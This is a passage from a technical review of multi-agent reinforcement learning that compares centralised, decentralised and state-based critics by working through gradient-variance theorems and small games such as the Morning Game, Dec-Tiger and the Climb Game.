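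Finally, *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how far multi-agent methods fall short of a nearly optimal policy, which a ranking of algorithms does not show. Each of four agents inspects and repairs one deteriorating component, and the system is small enough for a planning algorithm to compute a nearly optimal policy for a single central controller. When all four components had to work, the multi-agent methods did 0.3% worse on average than that policy. When only one had to work, they did 10.3% worse, because the agents had to agree on which components to maintain and which to neglect.

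The best method in that hardest case had a centralised critic and shared parameters, and it lost 6.3%. That is better than the average, but the central controller can combine information about all four components whenever it acts. Agents that act only on local information may be unable to match it, however good their critic is.

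## Whether a centralised critic lowers or raises gradient variance

On many benchmarks, giving the critic more information barely changes the final score. One possible reason is that the extra information adds noise to the actors' updates, and an actor with noisier gradients needs more experience to learn how to change its policy. Lowe and colleagues argued that a critic with every agent's actions as input makes the environment stationary and also lowers gradient variance, the scatter of sampled gradients around the true one. In 2021, two groups published proofs suggesting that such a critic raises the variance instead.

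### When success needs every agent at once

Lowe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-step game. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1. Agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $\theta_i$, a learned parameter that starts at 0.5. The team earns 1 if all the agents choose 1 and nothing otherwise.

REINFORCE estimates the gradient as the reward times $\nabla \log \pi$, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1/0.5 = 2$ for an agent that chose 1. Each agent's sampled gradient is therefore 2 after a success and 0 after a failure. A success has probability $0.5^N$, so the true gradient is $2 \times 0.5^N$ and the variance of one sample is $4(0.5^N - 0.5^{2N})$.

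| Agents | Samples with a non-zero gradient | True gradient | Variance of one sample | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.063 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

The variance falls as the team grows, because almost every sample is zero. But the true gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the signal-to-noise ratio, the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of a sample, gets worse. It equals $1/\sqrt{2^N - 1}$. To average the noise down to the size of the signal, two agents need 3 samples and ten agents need 1,023. (The MADDPG paper omits the factor of 2 from the gradient, which leaves this ratio unchanged.)

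The proposition printed in the MADDPG paper uses a reward for any agreement, whether all agents choose 1 or all choose 0. When each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5, the true gradient of that reward is zero, so no step could be in the right direction. This is because a small move towards 1 raises the probability of agreeing on 1 by exactly as much as it lowers the probability of agreeing on 0. The proof instead uses a reward given only when all agents choose 1, and the result holds for that reward.

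A centralised critic removes none of the uncertainty about the other agents' actions in Lowe and colleagues' own example, although they end their analysis by suggesting that it largely does. The exact value of a joint action in a one-step game is its reward, so an exact centralised critic outputs 1 if all the agents chose 1 and 0 otherwise. The actor gets the same signal as it would from REINFORCE, so the table above still applies.

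An exact decentralised critic would do much better. Its value for choosing 1 is the probability that everyone else also chooses 1, which is $0.5^{N-1}$, and its value for choosing 0 is zero. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 1 for any number of agents. If the agent also subtracts its average value, $0.5^N$, as a baseline, every sample gives the true gradient and the variance is zero. With ten agents, however, the critic first has to learn a value of about 0.002 from a game that gives a reward on average once in 1,024 episodes.

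### Two theorems about exact critics

Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that this pattern is general. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lyu, Baisero and colleagues restated the proofs without the earlier version's assumption that agents remember only a fixed number of past steps.

Let $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the team's expected return given all the agents' histories and actions, and let $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ be the expected return given only agent $i$'s. If both are exact, the decentralised value is the average of the centralised one over everything agent $i$ does not know:

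$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \right].$$

The two critics give agent $i$ the sampled gradients

$$g^C = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i), \qquad g^D = Q_i(h_i, a_i) \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i).$$

According to the first theorem, the two gradients are equal on average. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. With those two fixed, averaging $g^C$ over the other agents' histories and actions leaves this factor unchanged and turns $Q$ into $Q_i$, which gives $g^D$. Since this holds for every $h_i$ and $a_i$, it holds overall. A centralised critic therefore does not, on average, move the actors towards better cooperation, and they are just as likely to settle on a poor joint policy.

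The second theorem is that $g^C$ varies at least as much as $g^D$. Because $g^D$ is the average of $g^C$ given $h_i$ and $a_i$, the variance of $g^C$ is the variance of $g^D$ plus whatever scatter remains around that average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g^C) = \mathrm{Var}(g^D) + \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big) \; \|\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i)\|^2 \right].$$

The last term cannot be negative. It is zero only if the other agents' histories and actions do not affect the value wherever agent $i$'s policy can still change.

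Lyu and colleagues claimed slightly too much in their 2021 proof. They argued that every entry of the gradient's covariance matrix is at least as large with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one, because the outer product of a vector with itself has no negative entries. But the outer product of $(1, -1)$ with itself has $-1$ off the diagonal. The 2024 version restricts the claim to the diagonal entries, which are the variances, so the theorem stands.

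Both theorems assume that the critics have learned the exact values for the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic, though it is a standard assumption in convergence proofs. The theorems also require the centralised critic to take the agents' histories as input. A critic that takes only the true state can be biased, which is a separate problem.

### Noise from other agents' actions: the Morning Game

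The extra variance arises because the other agents choose their actions at random and because they have seen things that agent $i$ has not. Lyu and colleagues call these two parts multi-action variance and multi-observation variance, and illustrate each with a small game.

In the Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. Both agents start by choosing at random with equal probability.

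When the first agent picks cereal, an exact centralised critic values that choice at 3 if its partner picked milk and 0 if its partner picked vodka. An exact decentralised critic values it at 1.5 every time. For pickles, the centralised value is 0 or 1 and the decentralised value is always 0.5. On average, both critics value cereal above pickles by the same margin, but with the centralised critic the size of each update depends on the partner's drink.

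Suppose the first agent has a single parameter, as in the two-action example at the start of the report, so that $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 after cereal and −0.5 after pickles. The gradient averages 0.25 with either critic, but its variance is 0.5625 with the centralised critic and 0.25 with the decentralised one. The difference of 0.3125 matches the extra term in the theorem. The centralised value has a variance of 2.25 after cereal and 0.25 after pickles, which averages 1.25, and multiplying by $0.5^2$ gives 0.3125.

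After both critics have learned, the centralised critic's output still jumps between 3 and 0, while the decentralised critic's output is steady. Lyu and colleagues ran the game 200 times with each method, and for both foods the variance of the gradient within a run was zero with the decentralised critic and above zero with the centralised one. The common intuition that a centralised critic is less noisy comes from its steadier learning targets.

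This kind of noise decreases as the agents' policies become more deterministic. If the second agent always chooses milk, both critics assign cereal a value of 3.

### Noise from other agents' observations: the Guess Game

Noise from observations can remain even if every policy is deterministic. In the Guess Game, two agents each see their own randomly flipped coin and then name a side. The team's reward is 10 if both agents name the side showing on the other's coin, −10 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

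Neither agent can see the other's coin. If both guess at random, an exact decentralised critic gives every choice a value of 0, with no variance. An exact centralised critic takes both coins and both guesses as input. It outputs 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^2 = 50$. All of that variance enters the actors' updates without helping them, because neither agent can base its guess on the other's coin.

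Lyu and colleagues state that the decentralised value is 0 for any pair of policies, but this is not quite right. If the second agent always says heads, the first agent's value is 5 when its own coin shows heads and −5 when it shows tails. Their conclusion still holds, because the first agent's own guess does not affect either value.

In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues added a third action that always earns 5 if both agents choose it, the best that agents with only their own observations can achieve. Agents with decentralised critics settled on it reliably, while agents with a centralised critic did so less steadily. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 widened the difference, and larger batches narrowed it. The effect of batch size fits the theorem, since averaging over more samples reduces noise but not bias.

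### Critics that estimate V, and deterministic actors

The theorems compare actors that multiply $\nabla \log \pi$ by the critic's $Q$. IPPO and MAPPO instead use the sampled rewards minus a critic's estimate of $V$. In the Morning Game, $V$ is 1 for both algorithms, so cereal gives a signal of 2 or −1 in both, depending on the partner's drink. The partner's choice affects the sampled reward, so IPPO's independent critic does not average it out, and the two algorithms are equally noisy in this game.

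A centralised critic can even lower the variance when its estimate is subtracted in this way. Suppose a team earns 10 whenever a lamp is green, which happens half the time, and 1 more whenever agent 1 pushes a button. Only agent 2 can see the lamp, and agent 1 pushes half the time. The four possible rewards are 11, 10, 1 and 0. Subtracting an independent critic's estimate of 5.5 leaves 5.5, 4.5, −4.5 and −5.5, which depend much more on the lamp than on the button. A centralised critic that takes the lamp's colour as input estimates 10.5 or 0.5, and subtracting that leaves 0.5 after every push and −0.5 otherwise. With one parameter as before, the gradient variance falls from 6.25 to zero.

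A centralised critic tends to raise gradient variance when its value replaces the return, and can lower it when it serves as a baseline for sampled returns. With the settings that IPPO and MAPPO typically use, most of the advantage comes from sampled rewards, so their critics serve mainly as baselines. This may partly explain why MAPPO outperforms IPPO in Hanabi, where the centralised critic's input includes cards that the players cannot see.

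MADDPG falls outside the theorems for another reason. Its actors are deterministic and follow the critic's gradient, which neither theorem covers. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explicitly leaves MADDPG out of its analysis. If the critic evaluates the other agents' current actions, the deterministic policies add no randomness, so only the noise from observations remains.

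However, standard MADDPG takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, which brings the randomness back. In the cart example, if half the stored actions of robot 2 are 0.2 and half are 0.8, the slope for robot 1 is 0.6 or −0.6. A decentralised critic that fits the same data perfectly has a slope of 0 every time. The two gradients have the same average, but the centralised critic's varies more, as in the theorems. More samples would average out this noise, but not the error from using outdated actions.

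### Learning the critic: less bias against more noise

The theorems do not cover the learning of the critics, where a centralised critic has its advantage. An agent that acts on local information has to average over what its partners might know and do. A decentralised critic does this averaging while it learns, so its targets are noisy. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens in the actor's updates, so the noise is there instead. How much harm the noise does in either place depends on the task.

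Suppose a decentralised critic in the Morning Game moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. While the partner picks milk half the time, the estimate for cereal fluctuates around 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. If the partner then starts picking milk nine times in ten, the true value rises to 2.7, but after ten more servings of cereal the estimate has reached only about 2.3 on average. The actor's gradient is biased until the estimate catches up. A centralised critic doesn't need to relearn its values when the partner changes, because cereal with milk is still worth 3.

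The game in which all agents must choose 1 is much harder for the decentralised critic to learn. With ten agents and the same step size, a single success raises the estimate for choosing 1 from near zero to about 0.1, roughly fifty times the true value. Later failures then bring it back towards zero. The zero-variance gradient calculated earlier depends on a critic that would take so long to learn that the policies would have changed by then.

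Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice between centralised and decentralised critics is a trade-off between bias and variance. They expect centralised critics to give less biased estimates but noisier updates, with the noise growing as the number of agents increases. They don't expect either kind to be better in every case, but recommend starting with decentralised critics because the updates are steadier and similar agents can share one critic.

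### What the experiments found

Lyu and colleagues compared centralised and decentralised critics on many small cooperative tasks, generally with 20 runs per method and a grid search for hyperparameters. Both critics used histories as input, so they differed only in whose histories and actions they received.

Centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally well on most tasks, including predator-prey with limited sight, box pushing, several grid worlds and three easy StarCraft maps. Where they differed clearly, the decentralised critic usually did better or was more reliable.

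- In Cleaner, two agents earn 1 for each new cell they visit in a maze with two separate paths. The best plan is to split up. With a centralised critic, both agents ended up on the longer path.
- In three navigation tasks, Find Treasure, Cross and Antipodal, the agents only have to coordinate for a few steps to avoid each other or to open a door. Agents with decentralised critics solved them reliably, while some runs with a centralised critic struggled.
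- In Capture Target, two agents must reach a moving target at the same moment, and each sees the target only 70% of the time. The centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12.

The researchers attribute all three results to noise. In Cleaner, for example, agents with unsteady policies do not cover enough of their own path, so taking the longer path together looks better. They found a similar failure in Dec-Tiger, a task about gathering information before acting.

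These explanations are plausible, but the researchers measured the gradient's variance only in the Morning Game and inferred it from the scores on the other tasks. They argue that a larger grid in Capture Target increases only the noise from observations, but it also makes the target harder to catch and gives both critics more situations to learn. The centralised critic has to learn these for every combination of the two agents' histories, and slow learning could produce the same result.

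The 2024 paper adds critics that use the true state, and again reports no significant differences on most tasks. Decentralised critics did best where the task rewards steady policies. So the extra noise is real, but it does little harm on most of these small tasks, perhaps because batches are large enough to average it out. Most of the tasks have two or three agents, so they provide little evidence about large teams, where the noise should matter most.

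### How the noise grows, and what a baseline can remove

Kuba and colleagues worked out how large the extra variance can get. They also assume exact critics, and they let every agent see the full state, so the only noise from other agents is in their actions. For a single time step, the extra variance that agent $i$ gets from a centralised critic satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i^C) - \mathrm{Var}(g_i^D) \le B_i^2 \sum_{j \neq i} \epsilon_j^2.$$

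Here $B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$, and $\epsilon_j$ is the largest absolute advantage of agent $j$'s action when the other agents' actions are fixed. Each additional agent adds a term, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of other agents.

The sum comes from splitting the joint advantage into one part per agent. In the earlier example of two units facing an enemy, the joint action "both attack" is worth 10 and the average is 4.5, so the joint advantage is 5.5. If unit 1 attacks and unit 2 acts at random, the expected value is 6, so unit 1's part is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Unit 2's attack raises the value from 6 to 10, so its part is 4. The variance of the joint advantage, 14.75, splits in the same way, with 2.25 from unit 1's choice and 12.5 from unit 2's choice once unit 1's is known.

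In some tasks the noise does grow this fast. If each agent independently adds 1 to the reward half the time, the other agents contribute a variance of $(N-1)/4$ to the value that agent $i$ receives. But in the game where all agents must choose 1, the actual extra variance falls from 0.5 to 0.004 as the number of agents increases from two to ten, while the upper bound rises from 1 to 9.

Kuba and colleagues extend the single-step bound to a whole episode by dividing it by $1 - \gamma^2$. This treats gradients at different times as uncorrelated. Consecutive steps of an episode are usually correlated, so the single-step bound is the safer result.

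They then ask how much of the noise a baseline can remove. The variance at one time step has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}[g_i]\big)}_{\text{state}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{a_i}[g_i]\big)\big]}_{\text{other agents' actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a_i}(g_i)\big]}_{\text{agent } i\text{'s own action}}.$$

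A baseline that does not depend on agent $i$'s own action leaves the averages over $a_i$ unchanged, so it affects only the last part. The Morning Game has a single state, so the first part is zero. The remaining parts for the agent that chooses the food are as follows.

| Signal the actor uses | From the partner's action | From its own action | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised $Q$ | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |
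| Centralised $Q$ minus $V$ | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| Centralised $Q$ minus COMA's baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Decentralised $Q$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Decentralised $Q$ minus $V$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

COMA's counterfactual baseline removes all the gradient variance that a baseline can remove in this game. The remaining 0.25 arises because cereal is better with milk and pickles are better with vodka, so the gradient points in opposite directions for the two drinks. When each agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do, as in the team whose members each add 1 to the reward, COMA's baseline removes all the noise from the other agents.

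This agrees with the bound that Kuba and colleagues prove for COMA. COMA's extra variance over a decentralised critic is at most $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2$ per time step. This bound does not depend on the number of agents, but it does depend on agent $i$'s own advantages, which can be large if, for example, one agent's action can undo everybody else's mistakes.

### The optimal baseline

COMA's baseline is not always the best one. For a fixed state and fixed actions of the other agents, the baseline $b$ affects the variance only through the average of $(Q - b)^2 \|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the optimal baseline:

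$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\left[ Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i) \, \|\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|s)\|^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\left[ \|\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|s)\|^2 \right]}.$$

COMA's baseline weights each action's value by the action's probability. The optimal baseline also weights it by the squared size of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is larger for unlikely actions. An unlikely action changes the policy more when sampled, so it matters more that the baseline is close to that action's value.

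Computing this exactly would need the gradient for every parameter of the actor's network, perhaps ten thousand, for each possible action. Kuba and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, one number per action in a discrete task. For the usual softmax policy, the weight of action $a$ is then proportional to $\pi(a)\,(1 + \|\pi\|^2 - 2\pi(a))$, which takes almost no extra computation.

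"Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" gives an example in which an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 2, 1 and 100. COMA weights the values by these probabilities, which gives a baseline of 11.7. The optimal baseline weights them by 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, which gives about 44. When the agent picks the third action, its value minus the baseline is 88 with COMA and 56 with the optimal baseline, so a rare choice of that action changes the policy less abruptly. The variance falls from 1,015 to 673, about a third.

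Kuba and colleagues added the optimal baseline to COMA and to a version of MAPPO, with five runs per task. COMA did better and trained more steadily on all three easy StarCraft maps tested. With MAPPO, the optimal baseline reduced variation in the gradient's length on all eight tasks. The reduction was about two-thirds on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z and 40% on a map with 27 agents, but only 3% to 9% on four simulated robots with two to six agents. Scores also improved on most tasks, and on one StarCraft map the win rate rose from zero to 90%.

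That last gain is probably large more because of the weak starting point than because of the baseline. The optimal baseline needs a critic that estimates $Q$, so Kuba and colleagues replaced MAPPO's usual advantage, which relies on $V$ and sampled rewards, in both versions they compared. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, standard MAPPO won at least 85% of battles on three of the four StarCraft maps used in this test. The measure of noise is also incomplete, because a gradient's direction can change while its length stays steady. The experiments are still good evidence that a better baseline helps an actor that learns from a centralised $Q$, but they include no comparison with a decentralised critic, which would have none of the partners' noise to remove. Standard MAPPO would need a way to reduce variance without a $Q$ critic, which Kuba and colleagues leave to future work.

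## What the critic should see: the state, the agents' histories, or both

The proof that a centralised critic leaves the average gradient unchanged applies only to critics that take the agents' histories as input. Many critics take the true state instead. A simulator provides the state directly, and it is usually far more compact than a record of everything the agents have observed.

The actors choose actions from their histories and never receive the state. A state can have a much higher value for a team that has identified it than for one that is still uncertain which state it is in, but a state-based critic assigns the same value in both cases. Amato therefore calls such critics unsound in partially observable tasks, with errors that can be arbitrarily large.

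### Listening for the tiger

We can calculate the error in Dec-Tiger, a small standard test of cooperation under uncertainty. Two agents face two doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. At every step, each agent either listens or opens a door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and the agents cannot share what they hear. The episode ends when either agent opens a door.

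| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Lyu and colleagues analyse a policy in which each agent listens twice and then opens the door where it has heard the tiger less often. If it has heard one sound from each side, it picks a door at random. Each agent ends up at the safe door 85% of the time. Both are right in 72.25% of episodes, both are wrong in 2.25%, and they open different doors in the remaining 25.5%. The expected reward for opening is therefore

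$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175.$$

Two rounds of listening cost another 4, so without discounting the true value of listening at the start is −16.175.

A state-based critic has to value listening from the tiger's position alone. But the agents' next action depends on how long they have already listened, so the state does not determine how likely each action is. Lyu and colleagues fill the gap with an average over the time steps. In a three-step episode the agents listen twice and open once, so the critic's equation treats the next action as listening with probability 2/3:

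$$Q(s, \text{listen}) = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \, Q(s, \text{listen}) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-12.175)$$

The solution is −18.175, which corresponds to three rounds of listening on average, although the agents only ever listen twice. By symmetry, the value is the same whichever door hides the tiger, and it doesn't change however much the agents have heard.

| What the agents have heard | Chance that the tiger is on the left | True value of both listening now | State-based critic |
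|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| Each has heard left once and right once | 50% | −14.175 | −18.175 |
| Each has heard left twice | 99.9% | 17.93 | −18.175 |

After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93. Lyu and colleagues also give 19.93 as the value of listening at that point, which omits the cost of 2 for the extra round. With or without that cost, the state-based critic is wrong by more than 36.

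### Why the state is not enough

A state-based critic would be unbiased if its values, averaged over the states that are possible given a joint history, equalled the value of that history:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s|\mathbf{h}}\left[ Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \right]$$

Lyu and colleagues prove that this fails in general by comparing two histories that give the same probabilities over states. The average on the right depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both histories. The true values can differ because the agents may behave differently after each history, and the average cannot then equal both. In Dec-Tiger, one such pair is the start of the episode and the point at which each agent has heard one sound from each side. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door in both cases, but listening is worth −16.175 in one and −14.175 in the other.

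Biased values could still produce an unbiased gradient if the errors cancelled out, so Lyu and colleagues prove separately that the gradients can differ. One of their two proofs is a numerical example that contains a mistake. For an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice and opens the right-hand door, they report an average value of −0.854 from the history-based critic and 4.465 from the state-based one. But opening a door ends the episode, so both values are just the average reward, which is about −0.9 under the probabilities they list. The theorem still holds because the critics' values for listening differ. At the start of the episode, the state-based critic undervalues listening by 2 relative to opening a door.

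Lyu and colleagues point out that the convergence argument for COMA, whose critic relies on the state, holds only if the agents observe everything.

Most implementations learn $V(s)$ and train the actors on temporal-difference errors, where the bias is easy to see. In Dec-Tiger, $V(s)$ settles at −16.175 for every step. The error after listening is then always $-2 - 16.175 + 16.175 = -2$, while the error after opening a door averages $-12.175 + 16.175 = 4$. These errors penalise listening and give opening a door all the credit for what the agents learned by listening. With a history-based critic, the average value rises from −16.175 to −14.175 to −12.175 as the agents listen, and the errors average zero at every step. Amato expects agents with a state-based critic to open a door without listening first.

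The bias comes from using $V(s')$ in place of the rewards still to come. Subtracting $V(s)$ from a full sampled return adds no bias, because an agent's action does not depend on the state given its history. IPPO and MAPPO typically use $\lambda = 0.95$, which comes close to using the full return. In Dec-Tiger, that setting reduces the average error for the first round of listening from −2 to $-2 - 0.95 \times 2 + 0.95^2 \times 4 = -0.29$. This may partly explain why MAPPO does well with the state among its critic's inputs.

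A centralised critic that takes the histories avoids the bias but can still fail. When Lyu and colleagues trained agents on Dec-Tiger, those with a centralised history-based critic did worse than those with decentralised critics. The agents with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. That earns $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 50 = -15$ on average, which is better than the −16.175 of the policy that listens twice. Listening is worthwhile only if the agents then reliably open the same door, and Lyu and colleagues argue that the noisier updates made the policies too unstable for that. A state-based critic can also lead agents to stop listening, but because of bias.

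### Where a state-based critic is safe

State-based critics still often do well. Lyu and colleagues ran COMA on several of the original StarCraft II maps with a state-based, a history-based and a history-state critic, 20 times each. The state-based critic did best on most maps.

They attribute this to what the units can observe. Each unit sees everything within a fixed range, without noise, and units outside that range rarely affect what it should do next, so its latest observation is nearly all it needs. If the agents' past observations hardly affect their actions, a state has about the same value whatever the history, and the bias almost disappears. The state is also short and precise, whereas histories contain a lot of repetition that a critic must learn to ignore. Results on such maps are weak evidence about tasks where agents need to remember past observations.

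A task can be safe in this sense even when much of it is hidden from the agents. In one grid game, two agents try to meet but can't see each other. The best plan is to walk to an agreed spot and wait, and remembering past observations does not improve it. Lyu and colleagues put MADDPG's particle tasks in the same group, which would explain why using the state in its critic did no visible harm there. They warn that a good memoryless policy does not guarantee that a task is safe, because the same state can produce different observations and so different behaviour.

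The bias occasionally helps. In a game where two agents must push a heavy box together, moving it to a nearby target earns 10 and moving it to a distant one earns 100. Agents trained with decentralised critics or a centralised history-based critic pushed it to the nearby target, while those trained with a state-based critic reached the distant one. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a lucky exception. In a recycling task where each agent observes only its own battery level, agents did not learn to cooperate on the large items, which need two of them, with any type of critic.

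### Giving the critic both

A history-state critic, $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$, takes the joint history and the true state together. It is unbiased because its average over the possible states is exactly the value of the history:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s|\mathbf{h}}\left[ Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \right]$$

In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice and listen once more. They will then open the right-hand door whatever they hear. The history-state value is 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. The probabilities of these cases are 99.9% and 0.1%, so the average is 17.93, which is the correct value for the agents' histories.

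The price is extra variance. Here the critic's output is 18 or −52 although the agents' histories are the same, so the hidden state adds noise much as the other agent's coin did in the Guess Game. For exact critics whose $Q$ multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$, the three unbiased types rank as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g^{\text{history-state}}) \ge \mathrm{Var}(g^{\text{centralised history}}) \ge \mathrm{Var}(g^{\text{decentralised history}})$$

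A critic that only supplies a baseline for sampled returns need not follow this order, as the example with the lamp showed.

The history-state critic is the noisiest of the three, but it often performs best in training. On Predator and Prey, Lyu and colleagues found that it clearly beat critics given only the state or only the histories, especially late in training. The three performed about equally on most other tasks, though the history-state critic tended to lead on the more complicated or less observable ones. They recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. When the choice is between critics that take only histories, they advise starting with decentralised ones, which they also prefer when there is no simulator to train in.

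MAPPO is harder to classify. Lyu and colleagues count its critic as a history-state critic, while Amato describes it as state-based. Yu and colleagues settled on an input that combines the game's state with the agent's current observation, so the critic uses the history only if its network also has a memory.

### Why the extra information helps

The usual explanation is that a history-state critic is easier to learn. A critic that sees only histories must learn from the reward alone which parts of a long, noisy record matter, while the state already summarises the situation. Amato notes that the exact reason is still unclear.

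*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a partial answer for a single agent. In practice an agent compresses its history into a memory of limited size, so different histories can leave the same memory, which the paper calls aliasing. Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent remembers only the latest sound it heard, which came from the left. Given only that memory, the chance that the tiger is on the left is 85%. But the correct chance is 97% if the previous sound also came from the left, and 50% if it came from the right.

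For a critic that takes only the agent's memory, Lambrechts and colleagues bound the error by a sum of four terms:

$$\text{critic error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{learning}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approximation}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{aliasing}}$$

The learning term shrinks as the critic makes more updates. The approximation term comes from the limits on which functions the critic can represent, and the shift term arises because the situations the critic learns from differ from those it uses to compute its targets. The aliasing term grows with the difference between the state probabilities given the memory and those given the full history. Adding the state to the critic's input removes the aliasing term, because the state and the memory together determine how likely each next state and memory are. It also removes a similar term from the bound on how far the final policy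 falls short of the best one.

Giving the critic the state can also leave the actor with a larger fitting error, because the actor must use only its memory to fit advantages that now depend on the state. The analysis covers critics that are linear in fixed features and a memory that is not learned. Because it compares upper bounds, it shows where a critic that sees the state can do better, but not that it always will.

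### Choosing part of the state

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove for a single agent that the critic does not need the whole state. The gradient stays unbiased if the critic receives the agent's history and any extra signal that depends on the state, such as one hidden variable, an additional camera view or the action an expert would take with full information. The choice of signal affects only how well and how steadily the critic learns.

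They propose two tests for choosing a signal. The first can run before training, on episodes from a random policy. It removes the parts of the return and the signal that the agent's history and action predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without it, and checks whether the signal improves predictions of the return.

Ebi and colleagues tried both tests on a small artificial problem whose state has five features. The agent observes features 1 and 2, while the reward depends almost entirely on features 4 and 5. They scored each critic by the agent's total return over training. A critic that also received features 4 and 5 scored 16% higher than one that received only the history. Adding all five features gave a 12% improvement, and adding only the irrelevant feature 3 gave 2%. Results varied so much between the ten runs that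 the difference between 16% and 12% may be due to chance.

Ebi and colleagues also compared critics on 12 standard memory and navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. Critics given a well-chosen signal matched or beat those given the full state on many of the tasks. On one card-matching task, agents whose critic had the full state struggled to converge, which they attribute to the many irrelevant features in it. The full state was slightly better on two navigation tasks, and on one memory task the critic with no extra information did best. On the six memory and control tasks, they show only the best of the signals they tried, which biases the comparison in favour of their method.

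## Why agents settle on a worse joint policy

The critic's inputs affect the bias and variance of the actors' updates, but agents can settle on a poor joint policy even when the updates are unbiased and noise-free. Each agent judges an action by how well it works with what the others currently do. If an action earns a high reward only when everyone chooses it, it looks bad at first, so agents rarely choose it and their partners never learn to match it. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium or relative overgeneralisation.

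### The Climb Game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the Climb Game. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 1: action 2 | Agent 1: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
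| Agent 2: action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team does best if both agents choose action 1. But if both start by choosing each of their three actions with equal probability, agent 1's average payoff from action 1 is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −19/3.

| Action | Average value to agent 1 | Average value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19/3 ≈ −6.3 | −19/3 ≈ −6.3 |
| 2 | −23/3 ≈ −7.7 | −17/3 ≈ −5.7 |
| 3 | 11/3 ≈ 3.7 | 5/3 ≈ 1.7 |

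Action 3 looks best to both agents by a wide margin, so both learn to choose it more often. Action 1 recovers only if the partner already favours it. If agent 2 chooses action 1 with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly, action 1 is better than action 3 for agent 1 when

$$11p - 30 \cdot \tfrac{1-p}{2} > (6+5) \cdot \tfrac{1-p}{2},$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 65%. For agent 2 the corresponding figure is 61%. Agents that start at 33% and move away from action 1 never get there.

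Agents learn to avoid action 1 because action 3 never earns less than 0. If the game had only actions 1 and 2, action 1 would earn −9.5 on average with a random partner and action 2 would earn −11.5, so both agents would learn to choose action 1.

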